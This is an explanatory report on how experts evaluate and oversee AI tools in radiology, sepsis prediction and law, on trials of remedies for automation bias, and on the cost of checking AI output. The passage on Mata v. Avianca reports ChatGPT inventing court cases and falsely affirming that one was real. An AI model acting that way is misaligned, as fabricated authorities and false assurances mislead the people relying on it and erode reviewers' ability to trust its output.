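For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large American hospital, observing how 23 managers assessed AI tools. The managers were doctors, and most still read scans every day or every week. They looked first at each tool's AUC (area under the curve), the measure radiologists learn to use for judging any diagnostic equipment. AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with a disease than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

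The managers picked five tools with good figures and tried them on the hospital's own cases. The figures for brain tumours use a measure similar to AUC.

| Tool's task | Developer's figure | Source of the developer's right answers | After the hospital's trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline brain tumours | 0.79 to 0.91 | Outlines drawn by experts | Went forward |
| Estimate a child's bone age | 0.99 | Average of three radiologists | Went forward |
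| Find urgent chest X-rays | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists' diagnoses | Went forward |
| Find cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsies | Unclear |
| Classify lumps on breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsies, or a doctor's diagnosis a year later | Unclear |

All five did worse than the managers expected. One manager complained that the brain tool's outline "takes half the scalp with it".

The managers then looked more closely at the answers treated as correct when the tools' accuracy was measured, which AI developers call ground truth. They had already checked who supplied these answers and how experienced those people were, but not how they had worked. The mammogram tool had beaten radiologists by 0.11, but those radiologists had not seen the patients' earlier mammograms, because the developers wanted people and AI to have the same information. In practice, radiologists always compare new images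 with old ones, and the profession regards failing to do so as malpractice. The ultrasound tool also ignored the patient's clinical history.

Experts' answers can also be wrong, so scoring a tool against them can make it look better or worse than it is. Suppose a radiologist is right on 85% of yes-or-no questions and a tool learns to copy all of that radiologist's answers, including the mistakes. The tool will score 100% against the radiologist, although it is right only 85% of the time. If a hospital then tests it against a second radiologist, who is equally accurate but makes unrelated mistakes, it will score about 75%, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

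The hospital's disappointing results don't prove that the tools were poor. It tested the two breast tools mostly against one radiologist's judgement, which is a weaker standard than the biopsies the developers used. The managers recognised this problem and, according to Lebovitz and colleagues, asked how good they themselves were at these tasks.

The managers went forward with three tools for reasons other than proven accuracy. One said the existing way of measuring brain tumours was so bad that "almost anything would be an improvement". The chest X-ray tool only changed the order in which radiologists read the images, so a false alarm would do little harm. The managers' expertise helped them recognise bad outputs and see why the published figures were misleading, but only after they had tried the tools on their own patients.

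### How radiologists used unexplained advice

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina observed 40 radiologists in three departments that already used AI (*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, 2022). The radiologists made their own diagnosis before opening the AI's result, which came without an explanation. In all three departments, the AI's result usually differed from the radiologist's diagnosis.

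Only the lung specialists regularly used the results. When the AI marked a spot they had not considered a nodule, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the CT scan and compared it with older scans. They often changed their minds about some spots and overruled the AI on others. One said the AI occasionally found something real, so she always wanted to go back to it.

The breast specialists mostly dismissed the AI's marks after a quick look. On a typical day, each saw more than 100 patients and spent less than three minutes per case. Years of checking marks that turned out not to matter had convinced them that the tool added little.

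The bone-age specialists also rarely changed their answers. They compared a hand X-ray with a book of standard images at one-year intervals, while the AI gave ages such as 6 years and 4 months. In published tests, the AI agreed with specialists more than 95% of the time on whether a child's bone age was normal. These radiologists, however, found that its age estimate roughly matched theirs in only about a third of cases. Two people can disagree by a year about a child's bone age and still agree that it is normal, so both findings can be true. But a radiologist who expected 95% agreement on the age itself would conclude that the tool was failing.

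All three tools had good published results, and attitudes to AI were similar across the departments. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the lung specialists engaged more because the tool reduced their uncertainty, they had enough time, and CT scans gave them more ways to check a result. A bone-age specialist who doubted the AI could only look at the same X-ray again. So how much the radiologists relied on a tool depended partly on how easily they could check it, and a tool that is easy to check isn't necessarily accurate. The study lacked long-term records of patient outcomes, so it can't show which department judged its tool best.

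### Computer-aided detection in mammography

American radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD) on mammograms for years before large studies showed how little it helped. US regulators approved it in 1998. Radiologists used it on less than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

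Early laboratory studies of software that marks possible cancers on mammograms were encouraging, but they measured how many cancers it marked on selected mammograms. They did not show whether radiologists using it would find more cancers in ordinary screening, where about five women in 1,000 have breast cancer and nearly all the marks are false.

The first large comparison covered 429,345 mammograms at 43 American centres between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the centres began using computer-aided detection (CAD) during that time. Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007) found that cancer detection barely changed, rising from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. The AUC for radiologists' readings was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. With CAD, radiologists recalled 32% more women for further tests, and 20% more women had biopsies, according to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of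 Mammograms* (2007).

An NEJM study critical of computer-aided detection (CAD) surprised many people in the field. Ridley, in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*, predicted that it would rock the mammography community, which had long thought CAD promising. A year later, Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, still expected CAD to become increasingly important, although they wanted better designs.

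Optimism about computer-aided detection (CAD) had some support. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) reported an English trial with 31,057 women in *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*. They found that one reader with CAD detected cancers at nearly the same rate as two readers without it. CAD could be useful to a clinic that would otherwise pay for a second reader. But most American clinics already used only one reader, so this result did not show that adding CAD would help them.

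Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, from 2003 to 2009.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

None of these differences was larger than chance could explain. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD didn't change the results, so inexperience with the tool doesn't explain the lack of benefit. The 107 radiologists who sometimes used CAD found 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. This fits the harm that Povyakalo and colleagues found among the best readers. But radiologists may have used CAD on harder cases, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this smaller comparison.

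A single radiologist could hardly have discovered this from experience. Someone who reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year will see about 25 women with cancer. If CAD lowered the share found by two percentage points, that radiologist would miss one more cancer every two years, and would learn of it only if the cancer came to light later and someone told them. But they would notice at once when CAD helped them find a cancer. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, even on the most optimistic estimate, this would happen once in every 1,000 women screened, along with 2,000 to 4,000 false marks.

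Newer systems that learn directly from large collections of mammograms have been replacing CAD, and the evidence for them is better. In Sweden's MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, screening with one of these systems found 29% more cancers than standard reading by two radiologists and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, which supplies electronic patient records, released a model in 2018 to warn hospitals about sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill quickly. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but in 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test on their own hospital's patients and found an AUC of 0.63, as Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported.

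The gap came partly from different definitions of sepsis. One of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which were imprecise and not what mattered to patients (Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model also used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by flagging patients whose doctors didn't need the warning.

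*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that later tests of the first version of the Epic sepsis model gave AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Doctors at different hospitals could therefore disagree about whether to trust the model and each be right about their own hospital.

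Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They set the alert level in each health system so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. The table shows the results for the second version.

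| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% |

The second version performed better than the first everywhere. The first version's AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and at the same 60% level, only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

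Even so, most of the new version's alerts were false, and a doctor could not have worked out how many to expect from the AUC alone. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, 0.92, but a flagged patient there was less likely to have sepsis than one in Oregon, because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. Of every 1,000 patients at MetroHealth, about 18 had sepsis. The model flagged about 54, of whom 11 had sepsis and 43 did not, and it missed the other seven with sepsis. A doctor who took the AUC to mean that 92% of alerts were right would be badly mistaken, since only about 20% were.

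Experience at one hospital may not carry over to another either. The score that triggered an alert at the 60% level was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a doctor who moved between them would have to relearn what a given score meant. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and Tasi found that the second version's accuracy still varied considerably with how they defined sepsis.

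By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first, Wong and colleagues report.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers can check whether a tool was right more easily than doctors can, because anyone with access to a legal database can see whether a case exists. Some lawyers have still filed documents citing cases that AI invented.

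The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer with more than 30 years' experience, used ChatGPT for research, and the resulting filing cited several decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge could not find them, Schwartz and his colleague Peter LoDuca submitted supposed copies, which also came from ChatGPT. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

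Schwartz testified that he had not thought ChatGPT could make up cases. When he couldn't find one of the cases it gave him, he assumed the case was unpublished or hard to access. He had also asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes. He treated the program as a search engine, which can return an irrelevant case but doesn't make one up.

A legal citation gives the names of the parties, the volume and page where the decision appears, the court and the year. A person who supplies all of these in the right form has usually looked the case up, so a correctly formatted citation from a person is evidence that the case exists, but a language model can produce one for a case that doesn't.

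Suppose a lawyer reviews a junior colleague's citations, and 95% of the sound ones look right but only 5% of the faulty ones do. A sound citation is then 19 times as likely to look right as a faulty one. But if 99% of an AI's real citations and 99% of its invented ones look right, the lawyer can't use appearance to distinguish them. Checking whether the case supports the argument may not help either, since the AI can invent a decision that fits the argument.

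Legal expertise can still help someone who reads further. Judge Castel found that one invented decision had flaws in style and reasoning that appeals courts' decisions do not usually have. But a convincing summary can mislead an experienced reader. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), lawyers from two established firms, including the international firm K&L Gates, filed a brief in which about nine of 27 citations were wrong and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. Michael Wilner, a retired judge overseeing part of the case, wrote that the brief had persuaded or at least intrigued him. He discovered the problem when he looked up the decisions to learn more, and ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

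### Misjudgement, haste and cost

The two court cases involve different mistakes. Schwartz described a false belief about the tool, so his case is clearly a misjudgement. Cost contributed too, because his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. In *Lacey*, one lawyer used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to K&L Gates without saying so. The lawyers there failed to check the citations, but they weren't misjudging an AI tool, because they didn't know one had been used.

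A lawyer who knew the risk of invented citations would rarely save time by not checking them, though haste is a common explanation for unchecked citations. If looking up a case takes five minutes and filing an invented one loses the lawyer the equivalent of 100 hours through fines, extra work and damaged reputation, the check is worthwhile unless fewer than one citation in 1,200 is invented. A lawyer who skips it may believe the risk is that low or may not have thought about the risk, and the court record usually doesn't show which.

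Money makes the history of CAD just as hard to interpret. Its use rose after Medicare increased its payment for CAD, and Lehman and colleagues estimated in 2015 that Americans were spending more than $400 million a year on it. *A review of the current state of the computer-aided diagnosis (CAD) systems* lists better detection, higher profits and time saved among the reasons for adopting it. A clinic could therefore have bought CAD without believing that it made readings more accurate, and a radiologist might have used it because the clinic had bought it.

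Doctors may also have had little say over the Epic model, which came as part of their hospital's record system. The organisations that kept the first version may have overrated it or put off replacing it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to ask the people who choose or use a tool, before the results are known, how often they expect it to be wrong.

### Counting failures

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It contained more than 500 cases by November 2025 and was growing quickly. Many of the cases involved people representing themselves without a lawyer.

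This count can't show how often AI invents citations, for much the same reason that aircraft accidents can't show how often automation fails. The database leaves out filings in which the AI made no mistakes, invented citations that someone removed before filing, and those that no court noticed. Two hypothetical scenarios show how much these omissions matter.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
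| Filings prepared with AI | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Filings with invented citations | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share that courts notice | 50% | 10% |
| Cases in the database | 500 | 500 |
| Failure rate per filing | 0.1% | 10% |

Both scenarios produce the same 500 cases, although the failure rate is 100 times as high in the second. A growing count doesn't show that the tools are getting worse either. If ten times as many lawyers use AI and the share of their filings that contain invented material halves, the number of bad filings will still grow fivefold.

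The database also can't show whether experience makes lawyers less likely to make this mistake. Schwartz had practiced for 30 years, but thousands of equally experienced lawyers may have used ChatGPT and checked every citation. To find out, someone would have to sample AI-assisted filings by experienced and inexperienced lawyers and check every citation, including those nobody had questioned.

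## Trials of ways to improve experts' judgement of tools

A good remedy helps experts accept more of a tool's correct outputs and fewer of its incorrect ones. A general warning may only make them reject more of both.

### General instruction

Two results look discouraging for the most obvious remedy, teaching people about AI. The consultants who had a prompting guide did worse on the brand case than those with GPT-4 alone, though perhaps by chance. The physicians in Pakistan scored lower when ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors, despite their 20-hour AI course. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites this result as evidence that training in AI did not eliminate automation bias.

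The course could still have helped, since *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* included no untrained physicians for comparison. A later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also recruited only people with AI training. The consultants' trial included a group without the guide, but the guide taught people to write prompts, not to recognise tasks that GPT-4 gets wrong.

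Researchers could isolate the effect of teaching people where a tool fails by giving one group those lessons, a second group equally long lessons on AI in general, and a third group no lessons. All three would then judge the same mix of right and wrong outputs.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) describes a possible way to teach people a model's failure modes. Software groups the cases that the model gets wrong and describes what each group has in common, and people study the descriptions before using the model. Domain experts might benefit more than lay people. A specialist who reads that a program mistakes infundibula for aneurysms knows which of its marks to recheck, while a lay person would not recognise an infundibulum.

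### Exposure to a tool's failures

Trainers can also show people a tool's errors during practice. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 on 24 people who ran a simulated control system with an automated aid. Those who had seen the aid fail in training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that about one in five participants still followed a wrong diagnosis.

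Manzey and two colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 88 engineering students, who monitored the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. When something broke, an aid named the fault, and the students could check its diagnosis against tank levels and gas flows. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. It then gave each student either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before, nine (20%) accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the other 44 (5%).

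The early failure sharply lowered students' trust in the aid, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses for their trust to recover. Even so, they kept checking. Before accepting correct diagnoses, they looked at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for students who had not seen a failure.

Looking at the evidence did not always stop students from accepting a wrong diagnosis. Of the 11 who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that contradicted it, but four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The same could happen to radiologists whose hospital requires them to open the original scan before accepting a program's output.

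The protection also seems to be specific to the kind of failure people have experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used the same kind of simulation with 23 students and warned all of them that the aid could fail. About half trained with an aid that missed two of the ten faults. In the test that followed, the aid missed one fault, later missed another, and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

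| | Warned only | Warned and saw missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

A warning alone did little, but the first group learned almost as much from one real failure as the second had from the training. When given a wrong diagnosis, which neither group had encountered before, most students in both groups followed it. Similarly, radiologists who practise on bleeds that a program missed may learn to search unmarked regions without getting better at rejecting false marks, so trainers would need examples of each type of failure.

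These experiments involved few errors and lasted only a few hours. Students could also tell from the readings whether a diagnosis was correct, so they could check more without mistakenly rejecting correct diagnoses, whereas a radiologist who looks again at an ambiguous shadow may still not know whether the diagnosis is correct.

The method has rarely been tested with professionals. None of the 45 studies of clinicians that Jackson and colleagues reviewed gave users feedback on performance. *Radiology AI training and assessment* lists as an unanswered question how to give radiologists the confidence to override wrong AI results.

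### Explanations

An explanation of a tool's advice can help an expert spot an error by giving them something to check, such as a highlighted artefact outside the lung. But in the review by Jackson and colleagues, explanations improved clinicians' performance in only five of 13 studies. They made no difference in six and made performance worse in two. In three studies, explanations led clinicians to accept more wrong advice.

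An explanation is good evidence only if right answers tend to come with better explanations than wrong ones, and a language model can argue fluently for either. If the argument for a wrong diagnosis mentions only the findings that fit it, a doctor can check every sentence without finding anything false, and will have spent that time looking at evidence for the wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* says assured language plausibly makes automation bias more likely, but notes that the studies it found had not tested this directly.

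The form of an explanation may affect how well experts judge a tool's output. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone, and others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats, with its errors left in. The last column shows how often radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong.

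| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% (first diagnosis) | 2.5 points | 80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct a model's errors. The evidence for this is limited, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation. GPT-4 was also right on one more case when it reasoned step by step, so someone who copied every answer would have gained five points from that alone. The reasoning format still did better after a statistical adjustment for this, but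 it had no significant effect on the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

The list of five diagnoses did worst on errors, although doctors often use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. In three of the 20 cases, the right diagnosis was on the list but not at the top.

Doctors and lay people may also use explanations differently. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study in which Xu, Ghassemi and colleagues tested primary care doctors and lay people on images of skin disease. Lay people became more accurate with AI, but mainly because they deferred to it. They trusted a language model's explanations whether these were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. The doctors were not misled by wrong explanations, and did best when the AI gave a prediction without an explanation.

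Xu suggests that doctors check the explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use it to form an opinion. That would be a benefit of domain expertise. However, some of the difference could come from the tasks, because lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous, while doctors listed the diseases that an image might show.

### Stating confidence and withholding advice

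A tool that reports a confidence level for each output can direct an expert's attention to the doubtful ones, but only if its low-confidence outputs are wrong more often than the rest.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw advice from a simulated AI marked as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right half the time. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where right advice came with high confidence or wrong advice with low confidence. It rose by only two points where right advice came with low confidence or wrong advice with high confidence. People who had started with a wrong answer mostly kept it when right advice came with low confidence.

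The 20-point gain probably overstates what a real tool could achieve. Even a perfectly calibrated tool is wrong on one in ten of its 90%-confidence answers, and those errors would look as trustworthy as the right answers. The two kinds of label also appeared on different puzzles, which may not have been equally hard.

Only two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed showed clinicians how certain the AI was. One found that this improved diagnosis overall but made it worse when the AI was highly certain. In the other, explanations of low-certainty advice helped experts but not non-experts.

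A tool can withhold doubtful advice instead of labelling it. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how this affects people's response to the rest of the tool's advice. They gave 455 online participants eight personal finance decisions. The AI advised some participants on all eight. For others, it withheld advice on two of the first six decisions but gave it on the last two. In the instructions, the researchers told these participants that the AI advised when its input would be useful.

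The "experts" in this experiment were the 115 participants who rated their own financial skill most highly. Their acceptance of the AI's advice started at about the same level in both conditions, then fell when the AI advised every time. On the last two decisions, they accepted 53% of the advice if the AI had sometimes abstained and 38% if it had not. The other participants accepted 68% with abstention and 73% without. The self-rated experts also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained. Participants' accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention, so the result applies to people who consider themselves experts, whether or not they are.

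All of the advice was sound, so accepting more of it was never a mistake. The experiment therefore shows that people's willingness to accept advice changed, but not whether they became better at telling right advice from wrong. The researchers also chose at random which decisions got no advice, whereas a real tool would withhold advice when its estimated risk of error was high.

The benefit of letting a tool abstain depends on how well it can identify its weak cases. The invented tool described earlier gets 90 of 100 cases right but does worse than the expert on the 20 unusual ones. If the tool abstains on all the unusual cases and the expert accepts its other answers, they get 93 right, as many as with the best policy, and the expert doesn't need to know where the tool is weak. If the tool abstains on 20 cases at random, they average 89, one fewer than if the expert accepted every answer.

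### Answering before seeing the tool's output

Experts who commit to an answer before seeing the tool's can see when the two differ, and the tool can't influence their first look at the case. Zewe reports that people in the skin-disease study who saw the AI's explanation first tended to defer to it more.

Answering before seeing a tool's recommendation does not always make people more accurate. Jackson and colleagues found one study that compared the two orders, and clinicians did better when they saw the AI's recommendation first. The doctors in Everett, Bunning and colleagues' trial also scored slightly higher that way. These results fit with the skin-disease study, because deferring to a tool raises accuracy if the tool is usually right when it and the clinician disagree. Answering first is more useful where the tool is weak.

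*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, who answered questions alone and then with a language model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They adopted the model's answer 64% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong, but they also gave up their own answer 35% of the time when they had been right and the model was wrong. Those rates give a d′, a measure of how well they told good advice from bad, of about 0.74. That is better than the 0.43 in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, but still far from reliable. The study had no comparison group, so the higher d′ could come from the physicians' expertise, the sources or the questions.

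Answering first also takes time. Suppose a radiologist needs two minutes to read a scan alone, half a minute to compare the reading with a program's, and one minute to check the program's output without a full reading. For 100 scans, answering first takes 250 minutes, working without the program takes 200, and checking its output takes 100. A hospital that bought the program to save time would instead spend 50 minutes more than it did without it. It could limit the extra time by asking radiologists to answer first only on a random sample of scans and on the types of case where the program is weak.

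*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites a finding that endoscopists became worse at detecting abnormalities unaided after they routinely used AI. In the longer term, regularly answering unaided could help doctors keep the skill they need to notice a tool's errors, though that would need its own trial.

### Testing the tool on local cases

A hospital can build a track record for a program by testing it on the hospital's past cases. It would first decide which types of case to score separately, such as scans from each machine or bleeds of different sizes. For each type, it would sample cases whose right answers it can establish from later scans, operations or specialists who cannot see the program's output. Its radiologists would also read the cases unaided, since they need to know their own error rate to decide when to defer to the program. The hospital would then count the program's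 and the radiologists' errors for each type.

Rare types are the hardest to test. Suppose the seller reports an error rate of 5% on a type that makes up 2% of scans, and the hospital wants to know if the true rate is 15%. If each case is independent, the chance of exactly k errors in n cases with error rate p is

P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

The hospital picks a number of errors that will count as a warning. The table adds up the chances of reaching that number.

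| Cases of the rare type | Errors that count as a warning | Chance of a warning if the rate is 5% | Chance of a warning if the rate is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 or more | 8% | 60% |
| 52 | 6 or more | 4% | 81% |
| 100 | 10 or more | 3% | 94% |

With 20 cases, the hospital would miss the higher error rate 40% of the time. Fifty-two cases is the smallest sample that keeps false warnings below 5% and detects the higher rate at least 80% of the time. A random sample would need about 2,600 scans to include 52 of the rare type. Searching the records for that type is much quicker, as long as the search does not use the program's own output.

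The hospital should repeat the test after each update. It can reuse most of the cases because it already knows the right answers, but it should keep those cases from the developer so that nobody trains the new version on them. It also needs new cases when its machines or patients change.

A good record of a tool's performance will not help experts who ignore or misread it. The radiologists in Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues' experiment had read about the AI's performance, yet on average they were no more accurate with the AI than without it. In one study reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, performance figures increased clinicians' trust, which helps only if they had trusted the tool too little. Experts might find results for each type of case more useful than an average.

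### Ranking the remedies

Exposure to failures has the best evidence. Researchers compared it with both a warning and ordinary practice, and it reduced the number of errors people let through. They have not run a comparable test with doctors, so it ranks first partly because the evidence for the other methods is weak. Stating confidence ranks second, provided the confidence is accurate, because it had a large effect in the puzzle experiment and one medical study also found a benefit.

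Explanations rank third: they have had many more trials with doctors, but most of those trials found no improvement. Answering first ranks fourth because its effect seems to depend on the quality of the tool. Abstention ranks fifth because its main trial included no wrong advice. General instruction ranks last because no comparison here shows a benefit.

No trial has shown that experts make better decisions after seeing the results of local testing, so it is hard to rank against the other methods. A hospital should probably still start with it, because trainers can't show people a tool's typical failures until someone has found them, and checking whether a program's stated confidence is accurate also requires a record of its right and wrong answers.

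## What this means for expert oversight of advanced AI

Many plans for using AI safely assume that a specialist will review its work and catch its errors. For example, a doctor signs off a diagnosis, an engineer approves code, or a scientist reads an analysis before publishing it. This assumption is safer when the specialist can check the result without trusting the AI.

### Results that are easy to check

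In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture he had found with the company's model Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volumes near each point. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first, so two different inputs can never give the same output.

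The counterexample takes three numbers, x, y and z, and returns three others:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0), so no map can undo it. With x and y both zero, the outputs are plainly −1/4, 0 and 0. For the other input, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and the outputs are:

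−13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

−3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Working out the determinant takes more algebra, but it is routine. The mathematician Terence Tao called the whole check "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Finding the map was harder. Tao counted 1,299 conditions that the determinant had to meet, but only 120 adjustable coefficients in a general polynomial of the same degree, and thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to succeed.

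People can accept this result without knowing how often Fable is right, because Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. Their entry, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, is dated the day of the announcement.

Proof checkers also work on results too long for anyone to read, such as the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians verified by computer in November 2026. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement says what they intended, because a checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. They need to know the mathematics to do this, but not how the AI that wrote the proof works.

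### Results that are expensive to check

Most work has no equivalent of a proof checker. For example, Mihai Codreanu, an economist at Google, says that when an AI predicts what a protein does, scientists must test the prediction by making the protein in a laboratory and trying it in a living system (Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). Similarly, the surest way to check a complicated data analysis may be to repeat it. A reviewer who can't do that has to decide how far to trust the AI.

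Suppose p is the chance that a result is wrong, s is the share of errors a check would find, H is the number of hours an undetected error would cost, and C is the number of hours the check takes. The check is worthwhile if

p × s × H > C.

If an undetected error wastes 40 hours, a 15-minute check that finds every error is worthwhile as long as the AI is wrong more than about 0.6% of the time. An eight-hour check that finds 80% of errors is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong more than 25% of the time. A scientist can sensibly do the quick check while knowing almost nothing about the AI, but whether they do the slow one depends on whether they think the AI is wrong, say, 10% or 30% of the time. Knowing how reliable the AI is therefore matters most when checking is slow, which is also when people have the fewest chances to learn it.

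Scientists already spend a good deal of time checking AI output. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Those who reported that AI saved them time overall gained just under seven hours a week on average, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). Hall reports that 89% of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter, which is an hour and three-quarters for someone who saves seven hours.

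About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) names validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

The survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may include too many frequent AI users. It also relied on their own estimates of time, and METR's trial with software developers showed that such estimates can be badly wrong. And the hours people spend checking don't measure how many errors they find.

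In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked it to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. This is encouraging if they were looking harder where errors are harder to spot, but the answers to those requests may have been worse. The scientists could also have checked the answers to the other two-thirds outside the chat.

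Unchecked results can accumulate. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) uses "verification debt" for the checking that researchers still have to do before they can rely on a claim. Suppose an AI carries out an analysis in ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is about 60%. If a scientist checks five of the steps and corrects any errors, the chance rises to about 77%.

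### How many errors reviewers catch

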